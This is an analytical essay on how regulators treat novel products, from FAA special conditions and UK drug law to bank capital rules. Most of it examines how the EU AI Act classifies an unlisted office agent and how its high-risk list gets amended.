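The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies its strict treatment to the unfamiliar feature rather than the whole product. Under section 21.16 of its regulations, the FAA writes special conditions when its existing standards are inadequate because of "a novel or unusual design feature". A new feature does not need special conditions if existing rules already cover it well. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Special conditions* requires the conditions to provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the ordinary regulations.

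A special condition is a regulation that applies to one aircraft design. The rest of the aircraft still has to meet the usual rules. The FAA notice *Airworthiness standards* set special conditions for a small jet called the Javelin, which also had to meet the normal requirements for fuel venting, exhaust emissions and noise. If the manufacturer later adds another model with the same unusual feature to its certificate, the conditions apply to that model as well.

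This approach avoids treating a familiar aircraft as a complete unknown because of one new part. It also lets regulators act before they know enough to write a general category, since they can first see how the feature performs on one design. But it requires the FAA to foresee how an unfamiliar part might fail. In 2007 the FAA issued special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787. In January 2013 a battery caught fire on a parked 787 in Boston, and nine days later another overheated in flight over Japan. The FAA grounded the American fleet, and flights resumed only after Boeing had redesigned the battery installation. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Boeing had not designed for the worst effects of a short circuit inside a cell and that the FAA had missed this during certification.

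The procedure also depends on somebody recognising that a feature is new. Boeing certified the 737 MAX as another version of a 1960s aircraft, although it had new software that could push the nose down automatically. An international panel that reviewed the certification in 2019 believed FAA specialists would probably have asked for a separate analysis if they had known how the software worked in detail. The software contributed to two crashes in which 346 people died. As with 510(k) devices, the aircraft's resemblance to an older product drew attention away from the part that differed.

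### Banning by effect instead of by list

British drug law used to treat new substances as legal by default. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 names the substances and chemical families it controls, so a chemist could alter a molecule slightly and produce a legal drug with a similar effect. European monitors detected about a hundred new psychoactive substances in each of 2014 and 2015, far more than legislators could assess one at a time.

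The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 reversed the default for suppliers. It covers any substance that can affect someone's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Producing, supplying or importing such a substance for people to consume for that effect is a crime unless the Act exempts it. Possessing one for personal use remains legal outside prisons and similar institutions. The exemptions include alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, ordinary food and medicines. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 still governs the drugs on its own list.

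The Home Office's 2018 review of the Act found that open sale in shops had largely ended and that use among adults in general had fallen. However, street dealers had taken over much of the supply, and use remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners. The review compared the situation before and after the Act, so it cannot establish how much of the fall in use the Act caused. The decline in open sales is easier to attribute to the Act, which made them illegal.

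A definition by effect is much harder to evade by changing a molecule, but it leads to disputes about what counts as the effect. In 2016 the government's drug advisers concluded that "poppers", which relax the blood vessels and give a brief rush, did not act directly on the central nervous system and so fell outside the Act. Two years later, in a case about nitrous oxide, the Court of Appeal held that an indirect effect could be enough, which put the status of poppers in doubt again.

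Prosecutions over nitrous oxide collapsed in 2017 after defendants argued that the gas, which is also a medical anaesthetic, was an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal then ruled that canisters sold for recreation did not qualify for the exemption. The government still added the gas to the old list of controlled drugs in 2023. When a substance is listed by name, prosecutors do not have to argue about what it does.

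The Act has no counterpart to the De Novo request. Ministers can add exemptions by regulation, but a company cannot submit safety data for its product and demand a decision. This may be acceptable for recreational drugs, where the legislature did not particularly want new products to succeed, but it would be a serious defect in a field where most unlisted products are useful and harmless.

### Chemicals that were already on the market

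The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 regulated chemicals already on the market most leniently. Companies could keep selling the roughly 62,000 chemicals that were in commerce when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began its reviews, without supplying a basic set of safety data. For a new chemical, a company had to notify the EPA 90 days before manufacture, but it did not have to run safety tests for the notice.

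To order tests on an existing chemical, the EPA first had to find that existing data were insufficient. It also had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that companies produced it in large quantities with substantial release or exposure. Showing a possible risk was difficult without the tests. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had banned or restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. Those numbers are little guide to how many of the others were dangerous, since most chemicals had never been through the tests needed to find out.

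This is the sequence by which a taxonomy gap stays open, except that the EPA knew the names of the chemicals. The lack of scrutiny kept it from learning which ones needed control. A complete inventory did not solve the problem because listing a chemical created no duty to produce evidence. The arrangement also favoured old chemicals over new ones, whatever their relative safety, because only new ones had to be reviewed before sale.

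Congress rewrote the Act in 2016, after the original default had lasted 40 years. The EPA can now order tests without first making those findings, must evaluate existing chemicals in order of priority, and must rule on the risks of each new chemical before manufacture begins.

### Borrowers without a rating

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, money from shareholders and similar sources that can absorb losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for the amount, which national authorities then put into law. Under its standardised approach, a bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight and holds at least 8% of the result:

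capital = loan × risk weight × 8%

For companies, the weight can depend on an outside agency's credit rating, which runs from AAA for the safest borrowers down through BB and B. The following amounts apply to a loan of 100 under Basel II, the 2004 version of the standard, and under the final Basel III standard of 2017.

| Company's rating | Basel II weight | Capital | Basel III weight | Capital |
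|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA− | 20% | 1.6 | 20% | 1.6 |
| A+ to A− | 50% | 4 | 50% | 4 |
| BBB+ to BBB− | 100% | 8 | 75% | 6 |
| BB+ to BB− | 100% | 8 | 100% | 8 |
| Below BB− | 150% | 12 | 150% | 12 |
| No rating | 100% | 8 | 100% | 8 |

Suppose a weak company expects a rating of B. For a loan of 100, its bank needs 12 of capital if the company gets that rating and 8 if it stays unrated. If capital costs the bank ten percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the extra 4 costs 0.4 a year. The bank may pass that on as a higher interest rate, even though the only change is that an agency has examined the company and published the result.

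A strong company, by contrast, has a reason to seek a rating, because a rating of A would reduce the capital requirement from 8 to 4. Companies can choose to remain unrated, so if they responded only to these weights, the strong ones would leave the unrated group and the weakest would stay. The residual category would then become riskier than its weight assumes.

Under the rules, a company with a poor rating cannot exploit the difference simply by taking out a separate unrated loan. The bank must apply the 150% weight to that loan too if it ranks equally with the company's rated debt or below it. The company would have to avoid being rated at all, which is hard for many because bond investors often expect a rating. Agencies also charge for ratings, and most small companies remain unrated simply because they have no use for one. The calculation shows that the incentive exists, but not how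 many companies act on it.

Basel III, the current international standard, still gives an unrated company a lower basic weight (100%) than one rated below BB− (150%), although it requires banks to carry out their own checks on borrowers, which may expose a weak company. Unrated small and medium-sized companies can qualify for 85%, which reduces the capital for a loan of 100 to 6.8. The European Union uses the same basic weights. The United States removed credit ratings from its bank capital rules after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, so an American bank under the standardised approach gains no such advantage from lending to an unrated company.

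Regulators could remove the incentive by giving every unrated company a weight of 150%. That would raise the capital for each loan of 100 from 8 to 12, including loans to the many sound businesses that never needed a rating. A narrower rule could apply the higher weight only where the bank's own checks showed that the borrower resembled companies rated below BB−. This would spare the sound businesses, but the bank would be classifying its own borrowers and would need less capital if it found no resemblance.

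## How the EU AI Act classifies a system that its high-risk list does not name

Under the EU AI Act, the provider (the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name) decides before the sale which rules apply, and it has a financial interest in the result. Suppose, for example, that a provider sells an office agent that can read and send email, browse the web and pay with a company card. The same agent might book flights and sort job applications. The Act has no entry for office agents, so the provider has to work through the classification rules in order.

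The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed the high-risk duties, partly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. In May, more than three months after the legal deadline for guidelines, the European Commission had issued its interpretation of the rules in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, reports that consultation on the draft ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December, so the effect of the consultation is not yet known. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation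 of the Act.

### Six questions and a remainder

The Commission explains the Act with a pyramid of four risk levels. Gil Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid*, argues that the pyramid does not give a comprehensive classification and replaces it with a diagram of binary decisions. The diagram is closer to what a provider has to do to classify a system. The dates below come from the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

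| Question | Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Article 3(1) | 2 February 2025 |
| Does the Act ban it? | Article 5 | 2 February 2025 (a ninth ban from 2 December 2026) |
| Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one? | Article 6(1), Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Does its intended purpose include a listed use? | Article 6(2), Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| If so, does an exemption apply? | Article 6(3) | 2 December 2027 |
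| Do transparency duties apply? | Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |

The office agent is clearly an AI system. The Act's definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. It includes systems with "varying levels" of autonomy, so an agent that works alone all night and a tool that suggests the next word both qualify. The agent's greater independence has no further effect at this step.

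The bans in Article 5 could affect an office agent, though they rarely will. An employer may not use AI to infer employees' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Judging moods from the wording of emails would probably fall outside that ban, because the European Commission regards a person's way of typing as biometric data, but not the content of the text. Some of the bans depend on a system's effects as well as its purpose. The ban on manipulation, for instance, covers deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, whether or not distortion was the objective.

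The third question concerns product safety. An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that falls under one of the EU laws in Annex I and needs an outside conformity assessment. Those laws cover toys, lifts and medical devices, among other things. The 2026 amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude systems that serve only for user assistance, automation or convenience, such as an ordinary office agent. According to Osborne Clarke's text, however, even a system of that kind counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

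### Why the seller's description matters so much

The eight areas of Annex III are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. In paragraph 65 of the draft, the European Commission describes the list of use cases as exhaustive. A system in one of the eight areas is therefore not high-risk unless it matches a listed use. For example, the listed employment uses include analysing and filtering job applications, but not ordering office furniture.

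Whether a system matches an entry on the high-risk list depends on its intended purpose, as the provider describes it in its own materials. The European Commission calls this "the only relevant determinant" under Article 6(2). A CV-screening tool stays on the list even if a human approves every decision. By the same reasoning, a travel-booking tool that acts without human approval is still not on it.

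The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside that purpose that a provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers must assess the risks of such misuse only if the system is already classified as high-risk. If a provider sells an office agent for travel bookings and can foresee that some customers will use it to screen applicants, the Act does not require a risk assessment of that misuse just because it is foreseeable.

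The provider makes this assessment without needing anyone's approval. National market surveillance authorities can check the classification afterwards if they have some reason to. They can then reclassify the system, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified it to escape the high-risk rules.

### The exemption for minor tasks

A system that matches a listed use can still leave the high-risk category under Article 6(3). The provider must show that the system does at least one of four things:

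- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate things such as their performance, reliability or behaviour.

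Suppose a customer wants the office agent to handle job applications. Sorting them into folders by post would probably be a narrow procedural task, because it resembles the draft's example of a system that sorts school applications by grade without judging the applicants. If the agent also scores applications or marks some as "useful", the exemption no longer applies, because the European Commission treats scores and value judgements as more than procedural. Making a specific recommendation about whom to interview is not a preparatory task either. Ranking applicants by ability would also usually be profiling.

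If a system meets one of the conditions, the European Commission does not require a separate assessment of whether it is dangerous, and accepts that some risk may remain. But the Commission insists that the conditions be read narrowly and that the system meet the general requirement not to materially influence the outcome of a decision.

A provider that uses the exemption must document the system's intended purpose, the listed use it matches, the condition that exempts it and why it does not profile people. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. In 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish this registration requirement, but Parliament and the Council kept it.

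A provider that uses Article 6(3) to exempt a system from the high-risk category must document and register it, while a provider whose system matches no listed use has to do neither. Authorities can therefore look up the providers that claimed an exemption, but they have no equivalent list of those that concluded Annex III did not apply. An unfamiliar product is more likely to be in the unrecorded group, because providers can claim the exemption only for a use that Annex III lists.

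### What remains after the last question

The transparency duties in Article 50 apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also put a machine-readable mark on generated text, images, audio and video, unless the tool only assists with standard editing. An office agent that negotiates with a hotel by email would normally have to disclose that it is an AI system, and the emails it writes would need the mark. The Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*).

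The duties in Article 50 depend on what a system does, such as talking to people or generating content, and not on the sector in which it works. The Act can evidently regulate functions across all sectors. But Article 50 covers only a few functions, which do not include making payments or taking other actions without supervision.

A system is in the lowest risk level if it is not covered by any ban, any high-risk category or Article 50. The European Parliament's research service labels this level "minimal-to-no risk (not regulated)" in *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026). In *Risk levels*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives email spam filters, product suggestions, customer service chatbots and computer games as examples of applications with no or minimal duties.

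No article of the Act defines "minimal risk". When the Act refers to this group of systems at all, it calls them "AI systems other than high-risk AI systems". Article 3 defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but a provider can place a system in the bottom level without estimating either. The provider only has to conclude that the named categories do not apply, so the system's risk is assumed to be minimal without anyone having to check.

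Some obligations still apply at this level. Providers and professional users must take steps to support AI literacy among their staff, a general duty that the 2026 amendment softened. Data protection, consumer and product safety law also apply. None of these obligations involves a review of the system under the AI Act.

### One office agent, three descriptions

The classification of such a system depends on how its provider describes it. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft covers systems that providers present as useful for almost everything. If the provider's materials do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the marketing promotes the excluded use.

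Consider three ways to sell the same office agent, with the same email, browser and payment access.

| Description | Class under the draft | Main duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Broad: "Handles any office task for every department" | High-risk, since it can screen job applicants and nothing excludes this | Risk management, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, conformity assessment and registration from 2 December 2027; transparency since August 2026 |
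| Narrow: "Books travel and pays approved invoices", in all materials | Not high-risk | Transparency and support for staff AI literacy |
| Broad with a disclaimer: "Handles any office task", while the terms of service forbid use in hiring | High-risk if the marketing promotes hiring; probably also if the disclaimer appears only in the terms | The same as for the broad description |

The broad description is burdensome for the provider because it covers several uses on the high-risk list. Besides screening applicants, the agent could evaluate staff or estimate whether a private customer will repay a loan, and the provider would presumably have to prepare for each use. The conformity assessment is less demanding than it sounds because, for seven of the eight areas in Annex III (all except biometrics), the provider checks its own quality management and documentation without an outside body.

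Even under the narrow description, a customer may decide to use the agent to screen applicants. The European Commission says that whoever changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's obligations. The customer would then need documentation and test results for software it did not build. This rule is a safeguard, but it relies on an office manager realising that a new instruction to the agent has changed their employer's legal position.

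The disclaimer is the hardest case to settle. Suppose a provider advertises its agent for "any office task", shows it handling only calendars and invoices, and forbids hiring, lending and the other listed uses in a single clause of the terms. The advertisements do not promote a forbidden use, but "any office task" contradicts the clause, and the European Commission wants limits to be clear, concrete and coherent across all materials. The provider could fix this by repeating the exclusion in all its materials, even if the agent still screened applicants on request. Making the agent refuse such requests would be safer, because what a system can feasibly do also matters under paragraph 12.

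Paragraph 12 thus makes the default stricter for vague products. A provider's silence about listed uses counts against it, much as a new medical device in the United States starts in the top class. To move to a lower class, the device maker needs evidence that its product is safe enough, while the provider of an office agent needs consistent wording and, ideally, some technical limits to leave the high-risk class.

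It is also unclear whether the courts would accept the Commission's reading. The Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies, and a provider could argue that it never specified hiring. The counterargument is that a provider that advertises a tool for "any office task" has specified hiring along with every other office task. The second argument seems stronger, at least where personnel work is an obvious part of the customer's work.

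Payment access did not affect any of the three results. If a malicious web page tricked the agent into paying a fraudster, the loss would be the same under every description. Under the broad description, the provider would have to meet robustness and cybersecurity standards that might prevent the fraud, but only because the agent can also read CVs. The Act's risk management duty covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it may not cover a company's financial loss.

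High-risk duties will apply to a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly from that date. The Commission's draft still gives the old cut-off date of 2 August 2026. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Providers of agents release updates constantly, so whether the duties apply to an older agent will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

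### Agents that work together

A provider might try to avoid the high-risk list by dividing a task among agents. One agent collects applications from a mailbox, a second extracts each applicant's qualifications, and a third offers interview slots to those who meet a threshold. Each step could look procedural by itself, but together they determine who gets an interview.

In paragraph 75, the European Commission says that providers must classify several AI systems as a single system when they form part of a larger one and their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. The paragraph expressly includes agents that coordinate through linked actions, as long as those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. The minor-task exemption for one component does not exempt the whole, but a separable part that does not feed into the decision can remain exempt.

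Paragraph 90 of the draft denies the exemption to a system that is part of a complex interconnected system, "such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition about a high-risk purpose. Read literally, it could deny the exemption to a harmless document converter because an agent uses it. Paragraph 75 is the more sensible guide, and the final version should reconcile the two.

Paragraph 75 partly solves the problem of a form that has room for only one system. It works best when one company designs the combination. If a customer's office agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent, and neither provider planned the encounter, it is unclear whose intended purpose describes the pair. The combination must also serve a use listed in Annex III, so a group of agents that together emptied a company's bank account would not be covered, however closely the agents were linked.

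### Does the Act cover agents?

The Act arguably already covers AI agents without naming them, because it is technology-neutral and classifies systems by use. An agent that ranks job applicants has to meet the same requirements as an older scoring program, including logging and human oversight, which are particularly useful for agents. A separate category for agents would also cover those that only run harmless errands, and it would need a definition of "agent", which providers could avoid meeting by adding a confirmation button. The Commission's draft also classifies by use, bringing linked agents under the existing uses.

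The opposing view is that autonomy and tool use create risks of their own, which a list organised by sector will miss. An office agent in any sector can send confidential files to the wrong person, delete records or spend money. How bad a mistake can be depends largely on the agent's level of access, which Annex III does not mention. The Act requires the Commission to consider autonomy, among other factors, when deciding whether to add a use case, but it does not require providers to consider it when classifying their own products.

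Both views can be right about the text, because one describes how the Act treats agents and the other concerns whether that treatment is enough. They differ over a factual question, which is what kinds of harm agents cause. The existing list will cover most serious failures if these are mostly unfair decisions about jobs, credit and benefits, but however carefully authorities apply it, it will cover few if they are mostly wrongful payments, leaked data and damaged computer systems. Other laws on payments, privacy and liability would still apply to the latter failures, but most of them apply after something has gone wrong and do not require anyone to test an agent before its release.

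The amended Act includes agentic AI in a new Annex XIV, which lists codes for the kinds of AI system that outside testing bodies may have authority to assess. According to Osborne Clarke's text, code AIH 0401 is a residual category for emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". The code concerns only the competence of the testing bodies and does not affect a system's risk tier. It is still useful in practice, because a body that wants to assess agents must apply for that code specifically. But most uses on the high-risk list need no outside assessment, so these bodies are likely to assess few agents.

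### The separate track for large models

The office agent's provider probably did not build the language model inside it. The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems built on them, and the rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. Makers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. All makers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, but makers of open-source models are mostly exempt from these two duties.

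Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The maker must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. The maker may argue that its model is an exception, but the model stays in the class unless the maker substantiates this claim.

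The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the amount of computation;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- results on capability tests, including the model's autonomy and the tools to which it has access;
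- the number of users, with a presumption of high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model.

Makers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. They must also test the models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. The Commission can fine a maker up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

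This track suits unfamiliar systems better than Annex III does. A model can enter the stricter class without matching a listed use, and its autonomy and tools can count towards that classification. A maker that wants a very large model removed from the class also bears the burden of proof. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the category of general-purpose models is inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach. The threshold partly supports this objection, since the computation used to train a model is at best a rough sign of the harm it could do. But a maker can calculate that figure before anyone has thought of a use for the model.

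The systemic-risk track leaves a good deal uncovered. Systemic risk means a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, with a significant impact on the EU market and the potential to spread widely, so a single disastrous payment does not qualify. The duties also fall on the maker of the model, who may have tested it thoroughly without knowing that somebody would connect it to a company card with no spending limit. The office agent's provider chooses the tools, permissions and limits, but has none of these duties if it only uses another company's model. If the agent is based on a smaller model, that model's maker may not have them either. An office agent with the narrow description can therefore reach customers without anyone having been required to examine the agent, even if the model's maker examined the model closely.

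### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea and Colorado also list the fields their AI laws cover, but each leaves a different part of its list open. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, defines "high-impact" AI as AI that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields such as energy, health care, hiring and loans. The government can add fields by presidential decree, whereas the European Commission can only add uses within its eight areas. Until the government adds a field, AI used in it falls outside the definition. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, covers systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a consumer's access to education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or about the cost or terms. That list of fields is closed,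 but within each field the law covers any decision with a significant effect, without naming individual uses. Coverage also depends on what a system does once deployed, so the seller's description matters less than in the EU. Colorado's legislators postponed the law to June 2026 and kept debating whether to rewrite it, so later wording may differ. An office agent that decides which applicants get an interview would meet both the Korean definition and Colorado's 2024 one, but an agent that only pays suppliers would probably meet neither, even if it paid the wrong one.

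## How the EU list is amended and how long a gap stays open

If the AI Act's high-risk list (Annex III) does not name a system, few duties apply to it until the EU changes the list. The European Commission can itself add a use case to the list through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council (the member states' governments) can block but not rewrite. To add a new area to the list or a new ban to the Act, Parliament and the Council must negotiate and adopt an amendment to the Act.

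### What the Commission can change on its own

Under Article 7, a new use case must belong to one of the eight existing areas and be at least as risky as those already on the list. To judge the risk, the Commission must consider eleven criteria (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Article 7*), including how autonomously the system acts, how easily someone can reverse its results, and how well other EU law already prevents the harm. The Commission may count "significant concerns" about likely harm as well as harm that has already happened, and it may draw on reports and documented allegations.

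After the Commission adopts a delegated act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. An uncontroversial entry could therefore join the list within months of the Commission's decision.

It is less clear when the Commission may first use this power. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the 2026 amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews unless Parliament or the Council opposes it. But the amendment also postpones the part of the Act that contains Article 7 until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. This matters little in practice, because the high-risk duties for a new entry would not start before that date.

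### A risk that belongs to no area

The Commission can add a use to the list by delegated act only if the use falls within an area Annex III already covers. Software that screens prospective tenants is not clearly on the list, but the Commission could probably add it under the area for essential services. It could not add an office agent that pays fraudsters or deletes customer records, however strong the evidence of harm, because those failures can happen in any sector.

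Under Article 112, the Commission must assess the use cases and the bans every year. But it has until 2 August 2028 to report on whether the areas need to change, and then reports every four years. It may propose legislation sooner if it thinks this necessary. The original Act took just over three years from proposal to adoption, and the 2026 amendment took less than eight months. At those speeds, if the Commission waited until the 2028 deadline to propose a new area, Parliament and the Council would adopt it between spring 2029 and autumn 2031. Providers would probably then get some time to prepare.

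The Commission must also review the transparency duties in Article 50 by August 2028. These duties apply across all sectors, but telling people that they are dealing with an AI system does not stop an agent from paying the wrong person.

### What the first review examined

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, reported in March that the Commission had missed its August 2025 deadline for the first annual review. The Commission adopted the review on 20 May 2026 and proposed no changes to Annex III, after consulting the member states and the public and analysing a database of AI incidents.

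Most member states that took part saw no need to change the list, and seven confirmed this in writing. Two raised concerns about particular uses. Governments' suggestions included adding therapy chatbots and systems that help authorities decide on driving or firearms licences.

The public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organisations. About 20% of respondents (roughly 110) suggested additions to Annex III or questioned whether it needed new areas, and slightly more than 10% proposed new bans. The European Commission describes a "substantial number" of respondents as satisfied with the list, but it explains in a footnote that this includes everyone who left the question blank. Many of them may have had no opinion, or may have answered only the questions that affected their business, so the remaining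 80% did not necessarily think the list was complete.

For the third part, the Commission took 3,791 incidents dated 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025 from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor draws mostly on news coverage. Officials sorted the incidents into six groups and examined only two of the groups further.

| Group | Share | Examples | Examined further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the Act, or covered by other EU law | Almost half | Privacy violations, copyright disputes, military uses | No |
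| Regulated products (Annex I) | About 10% | Medical devices, self-driving vehicles | No |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | Not given | Deepfakes without a label | No |
| Hypothetical | Not given | Risks that had not yet caused harm | No |
| Possibly relevant to the bans (Article 5) | About 20% | Sexual deepfakes, scams | Yes |
| In an Annex III area | About 10% | Facial recognition, CV scanning, election disinformation | Yes |

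The last two shares follow from the Commission's statement that it examined around 30% of the incidents and that about two thirds of those concerned the bans. That leaves roughly 380 incidents in the Annex III areas. A substantial portion matched a listed use. Some, such as those involving cameras that detect traffic offences, seemed less risky than the listed uses, and a smaller proportion had too little information to classify.

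The Commission also found that a "considerable number" of events were in one of the eight areas but not clearly covered by any use case. This is the review's most direct evidence of gaps in the list, but the Commission gives no precise proportion because the database contains only short summaries of each event. The only group it describes in this category is political disinformation, mostly deepfake videos and images. It marked this group for further monitoring and left open whether its guidelines could bring some of these systems under the existing entry on influencing elections.

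The sorting scheme also seems to have had a gap. Suppose an office agent deletes a company's customer records by mistake. The agent is an AI system under the Act and the harm is real, but the case involves no regulated product, deepfake, banned practice or Annex III area, so it fits none of the six groups. An official would have had to choose the nearest group, probably the first, and the case would not have been considered further. Yet incidents like this might show a need for a ninth area. The annual review does not cover the areas, so the Commission had a legal reason not to examine them, but it will need a different method for the 2028 report.

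### Why hypothetical incidents did not count

The Commission wanted evidence of risks that had materialised, so it excluded hypothetical incidents and analysed only damage that an incident had caused or had been reasonably likely to cause. This is a sensible rule for counting incidents, because a news story about what AI might do someday is weak evidence of how often something goes wrong, and a few alarming predictions can generate hundreds of articles.

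The rule favours harms that are already familiar. An incident generally counted only if a product on the market had caused harm, or come close to it, and a journalist had reported it, all before June 2025. An agent released that autumn could not appear in the data, although the Commission did not publish its conclusions until the following May. Article 7 allows a broader approach, since it lets the Commission consider the likelihood and potential extent of harm. The Commission could have kept hypothetical cases out of its incident count and assessed the most plausible ones separately. The groups in the table suggest there were at most a few hundred hypothetical cases.

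### Three gaps and their dates

The EU has closed two gaps in the Act since the Commission first proposed it, and a third remains mostly open.

| Gap | How the EU responded | When duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, missing from the 2021 proposal | Parliament and the Council added a chapter before adopting the Act | From 2 August 2025 |
| AI-generated intimate imagery, not banned by the 2024 Act | They added a ninth ban through the 2026 amendment | From 2 December 2026 |
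| Companion and therapy chatbots, mostly missing from Annex III | The Commission is monitoring them and has proposed a separate law for minors | No date yet |

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Parliament and the Council were still working on the text. Parliament's research service lists the chapter on these models among the changes the two institutions made. If ChatGPT had appeared two years later, the EU would have needed a legislative amendment to cover it, because a delegated act can only add a use in a listed area and a general-purpose model has no single use.

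The law took longer to address AI-generated sexual images. Some of the incidents in the European Commission's data involved AI systems that can make nude or sexually explicit images of real people, including children. The Commission concluded that the existing bans on manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities did not cover such systems, because the systems do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. The harm falls on the person in the picture, who may never have used the system. The Commission recognised this gap instead of stretching the existing bans to cover it.

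The Commission had proposed the wider amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025, mainly to simplify and postpone other rules. Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X used its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, which probably added to the pressure for a ban on nudification apps. Bertuzzi reports that by March 2026, members of Parliament and national governments were pushing to add such a ban to the amendment. On 20 May, the Commission published its review, which found a potential gap. According to a note by the Council of the European Union, Parliament approved a text on 16 June that negotiators had already agreed. The ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026)).

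The annual review therefore did not start the process that closed this gap. The work behind the review may have helped, since the Commission had already told a member of Parliament in a letter that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes.

The ninth ban also departs from the Act's usual reliance on intended purpose. The European Parliament and Council explain in the amendment's preamble that a provider may not sell a system intended to make such images, or any other system that lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly makes them. An image generator sold for holiday photos can therefore fall under the ban if it also undresses people on request and its maker has done too little to prevent this. Legislators can evidently base a rule on what a system does, at least when they can say exactly which output they want to prevent.

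### Companions and therapy chatbots

The third gap has had official attention since at least mid-2025. One member state asked whether therapy chatbots sold as wellbeing tools should be high-risk, and AI companions and mental support chatbots came up repeatedly in the public consultation. In November 2025 Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, with parental consent for those aged 13 to 15 (European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). In May 2026 the Commission decided to monitor these products closely and collect more evidence "in the coming years".

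The Commission also pointed to laws that already cover part of the problem. Besides medical device law and the high-risk entry on emotion recognition, these include data protection law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The most harmful chatbots also fall under the bans on manipulation and exploitation. The Commission wants to see how well these rules work before it considers an amendment.

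Roeingh writes that the Commission's KIDS Act proposal of September 2026 would by default bar AI companions from reusing what a child told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Providers would have to assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards, although micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring. These assessments and monitoring would produce some of the evidence that the AI Act does not require. Parliament and the Council still have to adopt the proposal. An adult who relies on a therapy chatbot would benefit only if the provider changed the product for everyone.

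### Why two gaps closed and one did not

In both successful cases, legislators were already considering a suitable bill. That made action much easier, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2026 amendment could also have been used for companions.

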